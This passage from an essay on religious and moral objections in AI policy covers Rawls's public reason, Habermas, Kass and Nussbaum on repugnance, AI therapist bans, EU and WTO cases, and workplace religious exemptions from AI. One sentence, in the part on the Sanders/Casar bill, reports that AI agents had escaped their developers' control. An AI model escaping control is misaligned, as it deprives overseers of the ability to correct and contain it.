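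Campaigners also emphasise practical harms. Resistbot's *No More Blank Checks for AI*, a petition for the superintelligence ban, opens with higher electricity bills, strained water supplies and disappearing entry-level jobs. It pairs the ban with legislation to halt new data centres. Data centres raise local bills, which people can object to whatever their religious beliefs. In a poll cited by Cappelletti, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41% a year earlier.

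One reply is that child protection and jobs are moral issues too. The U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) treats work as a matter of human dignity, and it describes a Labor Day statement in which Archbishop Borys Gudziak called for protecting workers' rights as AI spreads. So a politician who talks about jobs may be appealing to religious voters as well as worried employees.

But this reply implies that religion is adding support to arguments that would exist without it. Secular unions would defend jobs, and secular parents would worry about chatbots, even if no church had ever mentioned AI. In the stem cell debate, the case for restriction depended on the religious argument, because without a belief in the moral status of the embryo there was little reason to restrict the research.

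The timing also supports the practical explanation. The Sanders/Casar bill followed a summer in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control and whistleblowers had gone public. A week before the bill's launch, 20 organizations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards, citing those incidents as their main evidence. The Institute for Family Studies and Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, both signed, so the alliance from the preemption fight had survived, but the letter contains no religious argument.

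Religious groups have therefore played a real part in American AI politics, but they have not been its main force. They would seem more powerful if legislatures began restricting uses of AI that offend many people but do little measurable damage, such as digital replicas of the dead or companions for healthy adults, because concerns about jobs, children and electricity would explain very little about such laws.

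## When is a restriction that rests on moral or religious objections legitimate?

A ban on AI companions for healthy adults would prevent little measurable harm, so its supporters would have to defend it mainly on moral grounds. Whether those grounds could make it legitimate depends on what "legitimate" means. A law is legitimate in the normative sense if lawmakers can justify it to the people it binds, and in the empirical sense if those people accept it as binding. A law can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. American drivers widely ignored the national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, even though saving fuel was a respectable reason for it, while many white Southerners willingly obeyed segregation laws that had no respectable justification.

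### Reasons that everyone could accept

The best-known argument against laws that rest only on religion comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, argues roughly as follows:

1. People who are free to think for themselves will always disagree about religion and about what makes a life good, even if they are all reasonable.
2. A law uses the state's power to coerce everyone, including people who disagree with it.
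3. Citizens are free and equal, so those who make a law owe the others reasons that they could reasonably accept.
4. Nobody can reasonably expect people outside a religion to accept a reason that depends on it.
5. A law therefore needs sufficient reasons that don't depend on any one religion.

Rawls mentions Michael Servetus, whom the authorities in Calvin's Geneva burned for heresy in 1553. Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted him dead, but nobody could expect him, as a free and equal citizen, to accept the reason.

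A senator who wants to ban superintelligence because only God may make minds would fail this test. She would pass if her reason were that nobody could control it, even if she were wrong about the danger. Opponents who think control is easy can still agree that an uncontrollable machine would be a good reason for a law.

Rawls treats secular philosophies in the same way as religions. A law that made AI tutors compulsory because this would maximize total happiness would also be illegitimate if the case for it convinced only utilitarians. His argument covers only constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, and it applies to judges, officials and candidates for office, not to sermons or newspapers. The duty it imposes is moral, because a legal duty would violate free speech.

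Under Rawls's proviso, politicians may still use religious arguments as long as they also give sufficient public reasons "in due course". Rawls thinks the abolitionists and the civil rights movement met this condition because their religious arguments supported basic constitutional values. The faith leaders who opposed the federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 met it easily, since they argued mostly from federalism and child protection.

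Critics mostly dispute the claim that lawmakers owe everyone a reason they could accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religion and Political Theory* gives the example of Sayyid Qutb, an intelligent and well-informed Islamic thinker who rejected a robust right to religious freedom on theological grounds. He had no reason *from his own point of view* to accept a law protecting that right. If every law must be acceptable to people like him, laws that protect religious freedom are illegitimate too.

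Defenders can reply that Qutb would accept religious freedom if he were better informed and more reasonable. But he would have said the same about them, and showing that he was wrong would mean taking sides on theology, which they wanted to avoid. Rawls himself addresses his argument only to people who already accept constitutional democracy. That answers the objection, but it leaves some citizens bound by laws that nobody has justified to them.

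### Does this ask too much of believers?

An atheist who opposes AI judges can give her own reasons, while a devout Christian who opposes them may have to come up with a second set of reasons that he finds less convincing. The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff objects that many believers can't separate their political reasoning from their faith in this way, because their religion isn't "about something other than their social and political existence".

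The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas accepts this objection. In *Religion in the Public Sphere*, he proposes that ordinary citizens and churches should be free to argue in purely religious terms, even if they can't think of a secular equivalent. Only secular reasons would count inside parliaments, courts and ministries, and the leader of a parliament should be able to strike religious justifications from the official record. Somebody must therefore translate religious arguments into terms everyone can understand before they reach lawmakers. Habermas wants secular citizens to help translate, which means taking seriously the possibility that a religious argument contains some truth.

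The Jesuits attempted this kind of translation when they turned the pope's encyclical into suggestions such as age limits on platforms. But translation can change an argument. Suppose a pastor says that no machine may sentence a man, because only humans bear God's image. A legislator might translate this as a right to a judge who understands what prison means. Evidence that some AI systems do understand this would undermine the legislator's version but not the pastor's.

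Habermas may also have shifted the burden from religious citizens to secular ones. In *Inclusion and accountability in the public sphere* (The Immanent Frame, 2008), the philosopher Cristina Lafont points out that a citizen who sincerely believes religion is false could not say so in a political debate if she had to treat religious claims as possibly true. She would lose the freedom to speak her mind that believers would gain. By contrast, *Moderate Inclusivism and the Conversational Translation Proviso* objects to completely excluding religious reasons from parliamentary debate and proposes a more flexible rule.

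Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier argue that each person must have a sufficient reason to accept a law, but that citizens don't need to share the same reason. A Catholic might support a limit on autonomous weapons because of Church teaching, and a general might support it because the weapons are unreliable. This standard treats religious and secular reasons equally, but it makes laws much easier to block than to pass, since anyone with a good enough objection can defeat a law.

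Wolterstorff and other liberal critics of Rawls are more permissive. They think citizens should look for reasons that will persuade others, listen to criticism and respect basic rights. Citizens who do this and still have only religious reasons for a law may vote for it. These critics point out that secular citizens also vote based on controversial moral views, and argue that a democracy should want people to support the laws they believe are just.

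### Is repugnance a reason?

Some people object to a technology because they find it horrible, even though they have no argument against it. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) argues that this reaction to human cloning should be taken seriously. People called cloning "grotesque" and "revolting", and Kass noticed this reaction among believers and atheists, and among both scientists and humanists.

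Kass claims that repugnance can be wise. To support this, he asks in a passage that Econlib (2009) quotes whether anyone can fully explain the horror of incest between a father and his consenting adult daughter, of eating human flesh, or of mutilating a corpse. He doesn't think the horror is suspect even if nobody can fully explain it.

His best example is the mutilation of a corpse. A critic can explain much of what is wrong with incest by pointing out that a father's power over his daughter makes her consent doubtful. But most people would object to someone mutilating a corpse even if the dead man had no family and had never cared what happened to his body. Some existing laws seem to protect something that is hard to describe as anyone's interest, and a law against making a digital replica of a dead stranger might be similar.

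The main case against Kass comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose *Hiding from humanity* (2004) discusses his essay as part of a broader argument about disgust and the law. In an interview with Reason, *Discussing Disgust*, she says that law needs anger at wrongdoing, along with fear and compassion, and explains that anger contains a thought about harm or damage. If a woman is angry because a company sold her therapy records, other people can check whether it did. Disgust contains a thought about contamination, which gives them much less to check.

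Nussbaum also thinks disgust is dangerous. First Things' *Two kinds of disgust* quotes her account of "projective disgust", which societies direct at groups they treat as contaminants. She writes that it rarely has a reliable connection with real danger and that it "engineers subordination". Disgust at gay men, for example, long helped keep sex between them illegal.

That part of her argument applies less directly to AI, because a chatbot isn't a despised minority. It could still apply to people who love chatbots, if a law treated them as perverts in need of correction. Her argument also doesn't rule out restrictions based on much of the unease people feel about new technology. Royzman and colleagues found that "disgust" at GM food may really be worry about a threat. Worry, like anger, contains a thought that others can examine.

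Kass concedes that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. He and Nussbaum therefore disagree partly about who should have to prove their case. Kass would require the people who want to clone a child to show that it is acceptable, while Nussbaum would require the state to show that someone gets hurt. Kass's approach is easier to defend when waiting does little harm, as with cloning, than when a ban would deprive sick people of a treatment.

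### A ban on AI therapists

Friis and Riley found that Americans did not want to automate some occupations, including therapist, however well AI performed. Suppose good trials show that an AI therapist relieves depression as well as a human therapist, at a tenth of the price, and 60% of voters still want to ban it. The table shows what each position would probably imply.

| Position | What the ban would need | Likely verdict |
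|---|---|---|
| Rawls | A sufficient reason that doesn't depend on a religion or a complete philosophy | Fails if the only reason is that consoling people is a sacred or uniquely human task |
| Habermas | The same, though churches may campaign in religious terms | Fails unless someone can translate the objection |
| Gaus and Vallier | A sufficient reason for each person it binds | Fails, because some patients can't afford a human therapist |
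| Wolterstorff | Voters who have listened to the other side, and respect for basic rights | Could pass |
| Kass | Deep and widespread revulsion at a violation of something important | Could pass, though unease about AI therapy may not be that deep |
| Nussbaum | Harm to someone | Fails if the system works as well as the trials suggest |

Rawls might not apply his test here, because licensing therapists isn't obviously a matter of basic justice. Habermas considers it unrealistic to limit the test to such matters, since people can turn almost any controversial law into a question of basic rights. For example, a patient on a long waiting list could reasonably say that the ban denies her healthcare.

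The words "however well it performs" rule out safety, the most obvious public reason, but at least two others remain. The first is that patients need someone who answers for mistakes, and software can't lose its licence. The second is that insurers might stop paying for human therapists if AI is cheap, so that people who want one could no longer find one. This second reason matters because it explains how one patient's choice can affect another's, and without it the 60% could avoid AI therapists themselves.

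Both reasons support rules milder than a ban. A legislature could make a licensed clinician responsible for each system and require insurers to keep covering human therapists. If those rules worked, the remaining argument for a ban would be that other adults should not want the treatment. I don't think that justifies taking away a treatment that works. The case is different for children, since the state already restricts what they and their parents can choose.

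These arguments don't make the existing Illinois ban on AI therapy illegitimate. Its supporters relied on patient safety, which is a public reason, and today's chatbots have not passed the test in the example. But a ban that rests on safety should end if the systems become safe. Legislators could include an expiry date, as President Clinton's bioethics commission suggested for cloning, and then find out whether safety was the reason their voters objected.

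### Poland's Christian defence of a seed ban

Courts usually ask whether a government had the legal power to do what it did, and avoid the philosophical question. An important European example is *Commission of the European Communities v Republic of Poland* (2009), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. Polish law banned the sale of genetically modified (GM) seed and kept GM varieties out of the national seed catalogue. Under EU rules, a country could not block a GM product the EU had properly authorized unless new evidence showed a risk to health or the environment.

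In its early letters to the European Commission, Poland relied mainly on environmental risk, the precautionary principle and strong public opposition. It developed a Christian argument only after the Commission took it to court, saying that the law reflected a Christian view of life, which opposes turning organisms created by God into intellectual property. It also appealed to harmony between humans and nature, and warned that treating living things purely as commercial products could undermine society.

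Poland had to show that these ideas were the real purpose of the ban. It pointed out that most members of its parliament belonged to parties committed to Catholic values. It added that politicians without scientific training were more likely to follow their ethics than complicated evidence about health and the environment.

The Court said Poland had offered only a general presumption about what its politicians believed, and that its earlier letters suggested other motives. It added that a country could not use the views of "a section of public opinion" to challenge a common EU rule unilaterally. Poland lost for lack of evidence, and the Court expressly declined to decide whether ethical or religious reasons could ever justify such a ban.

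Legislators who restrict AI on moral grounds should say so at the time. This is in some tension with public reason. A politician who hides her religious motives behind environmental ones, because she thinks only secular reasons are respectable, leaves no record of the purpose that her government may later need to prove. Rawls's proviso allows her to give both kinds of reason, which would be safer in court and more honest.

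The same problem could arise under the EU's AI Act, which sets common rules and generally stops member states from adding restrictions on AI systems unless the Act allows them. A country that banned AI therapists for moral reasons would probably have to argue, as Poland did, that its law had a different aim from the common rules.

An explicit opt-out is more reliable. After the EU let governments refuse GM crops on their own territory, an Italian farmer planted modified maize despite Italy's ban. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the ban in February 2026 (*Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified*, 2026). Under the EU procedure, Italy had asked for its territory to be excluded, and the company holding the authorization had tacitly consented. If AI legislation included a similar procedure, judges would not have to decide whether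 a parliament's moral convictions were sincere.

### Seals and public morals

World trade law accepts morality as a reason for restrictions. The EU banned most seal products in 2009 because many Europeans thought commercial seal hunts were cruel, but it made an exception for Inuit and other indigenous hunters. Canada and Norway complained to the World Trade Organization. Nearly all seal products from Greenland qualified for the exception, while most from Canada and Norway did not.

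In May 2014 the WTO's Appellate Body agreed that the EU's ban on seal products was necessary to protect public morals. Howse, Langille and Sykes explain in ASIL's *Sealing the Deal* that governments have fairly wide latitude to define public morals by their own values, though the moral concern has to be genuine. Canada argued that the EU was inconsistent because it tolerated suffering in slaughterhouses and other kinds of hunting. The Appellate Body rejected this argument, reasoning that a government may set different levels of protection even for similar moral concerns (quoted in International Economic Law and Policy Blog, *There's No "Consistency" Requirement for Animal Welfare and Public Morals*, 2014).

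The EU still lost on how it applied the ban. Whitsitt and Bankes point to the Appellate Body's finding that indigenous hunts raised the same animal welfare concerns as other hunts, and that the EU had done nothing to make them less cruel. The exception for indigenous hunts was also vague enough to let in some products of commercial hunts, and the EU had made too little effort to help Canadian Inuit use it. The Appellate Body therefore found the discrimination "arbitrary or unjustifiable". The EU could fix these faults without giving up the ban.

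AI services would mostly fall under a separate WTO agreement, which has a similar exception for public morals. A country could probably ban AI companions on moral grounds without also banning pornography or violent games. But if it banned foreign companions and exempted a domestic one that worked the same way, it would have trouble explaining what moral concern the exemption served. Asking whether an exemption serves the stated moral concern is also useful outside trade law. If a parliament calls AI therapy an affront to human dignity but allows it in prisons to save money, people have good reason to doubt that dignity was the purpose.

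### Will people accept the decision?

A law with a good justification can still fail to win acceptance. In 2009, Linda Skitka and her colleagues Christopher Bauman, Brad Lytle and Daniel Wisneski published analyses of a national survey about the Supreme Court and physician-assisted suicide. People with stronger moral convictions about assisted suicide trusted the Court less to make the right decision, while more religious people trusted it more.

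One explanation is that religious life teaches respect for authority, whereas people who are already sure of the right answer see no need for a judge. The data are correlational, though, and religious Americans may have expected a Court with a new conservative chief justice to agree with them.

If the pattern also holds for AI, religious voters may be fairly willing to let a court or regulator settle a dispute, but people who see the issue in moral terms may not be, whether or not they are religious. A regulator that declared AI therapists safe would then have the least influence on the people who objected most strongly.

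Moral conviction also makes bargaining harder. Kovacheff and colleagues describe an experiment in which a hypothetical man, Robert, had to choose between spending $100,000 to save one child and spending it on hospital improvements. Robert saved the child, but participants still wanted to punish him for being willing to consider the alternative. The experimenters assumed that participants held children's lives sacred but didn't measure whether they did. The result nonetheless suggests why a politician might fear being seen to negotiate over AI judges, even if she then voted to ban them.

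People who are certain they are right can also become less concerned about procedure. According to Kovacheff and colleagues, people who are convinced before a trial that a defendant is guilty tend to discount due process and care mainly that he is punished. Campaigners who are certain that superintelligence is evil might similarly excuse a president who banned it without legal authority. Opponents of a ban might also excuse a court that struck down a properly passed law.

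These drawbacks are real, but refusing to compromise is sometimes right. American politicians repeatedly compromised over slavery, and the abolitionists who rejected those compromises were correct. Kovacheff and colleagues, whose article is mostly about the harm morality does, also say that cooperation would collapse without it. Shared moral rules can be useful because people don't reconsider them each time. An army that reconsidered poison gas before every battle would probably use it more often than one that treated it as taboo, and some people want a similar taboo on machines that decide to kill.

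Refusing a compromise makes sense when the compromise would leave in place the wrong that prompted the objection. Suppose a campaigner objects to hiring algorithms because no human considers the applicant. A rule requiring a manager to read each rejected application, with enough time to change the decision, would remove that wrong, so the campaigner would have little reason to hold out for a ban. If the manager had only ten seconds per application, the wrong would remain and the campaigner would be right to refuse.

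### Alternatives to a ban

Governments can also respond to moral objections by asking an ethics commission to examine the reasons behind them and, in Habermas's terms, do some of the translating. Kass complained that such commissions "grind down large questions of morals into small questions of procedure", partly because utilitarianism is the only moral language that all their members will accept. The commission that President Clinton asked to report on cloning had eighteen members, half of them scientists, and 90 days to finish. A commission on AI could meet part of Kass's complaint by publishing the objections it could not translate, along with its reasons for rejecting them.

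A citizens' assembly gives the task to ordinary people chosen by lottery. Ireland used one for abortion, a highly moralized issue. Its 99 members heard from experts and campaigners in 2016 and 2017 and recommended much more liberal laws. In 2018, about two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. We can't tell how much the assembly contributed, since opinion had been moving in the same direction for years. An assembly on AI therapists could at least ask members what they would think if the systems worked well, and give them several weekends to answer instead of a few seconds. However, its members may change their minds while the rest of the public does not.

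Labels are the mildest option and are easy to justify because they take no choice away from anyone. Requiring chatbots to identify themselves helps people who want to avoid AI, as long as a human alternative still exists, but it doesn't address the objection that nobody should confide in a machine.

A religious exemption protects the objector instead of restricting the technology. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act requires employers to accommodate sincere religious beliefs unless doing so causes "undue hardship". The Supreme Court made it harder for employers to refuse in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), a case about a Christian mail carrier who would not work on Sundays. An employer must now show that the accommodation would impose a substantial burden in the context of its whole business.

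Some workers have begun asking for exemptions from using AI. *For Some Workers, AI Resistance Is a Matter of Faith* (Sargeant and VanFleteren, 2026) describes Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina who received an exemption in May. She argued that using AI conflicted with her Unitarian Universalist faith's emphasis on the worth of every person, and also cited ethical and environmental concerns. Her employer agreed voluntarily, so the case set no legal precedent.

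Lawyers disagree about whether employees' religious objections to using AI would succeed in court. Cullen (2026), in *Pope's Warning Raises Prospect Of AI, Faith Friction At Work*, quotes a lawyer for employers who expects such claims to "fail miserably" because he sees no legitimate connection between AI and religion. Another said her clients were already receiving requests in religious terms. Many of the lawyers did not read Pope Leo's encyclical as a basis for refusing to use AI, but that may not matter much because, as Sargeant and VanFleteren explain, courts consider whether the employee's own belief is sincere, not whether it matches official doctrine. Courts took this approach in Covid-19 vaccine disputes, when many workers sought exemptions although others of the same faith accepted the vaccine.

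The harder question may be which objections count as religious. An employee who objects only because AI takes jobs or harms the environment is probably expressing a political view, which Title VII doesn't protect. Title VII may protect her objection if she says her faith requires her to protect workers and the environment. Federal guidelines also cover some non-religious moral beliefs that people hold as strongly as religious ones, so an atheist who objects because of such a belief might qualify too.

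How much hardship an exemption causes will depend on the job. A company that uses AI only occasionally can excuse one employee from using it fairly easily, while a company that has built AI into most of its work may not be able to. Employers can point to lost productivity, but Sargeant and VanFleteren note that workers who did the same job well without AI before it was introduced can reply that the tools are convenient but not necessary. That reply will weaken as employers redesign jobs around AI and fewer people remember doing them without it.
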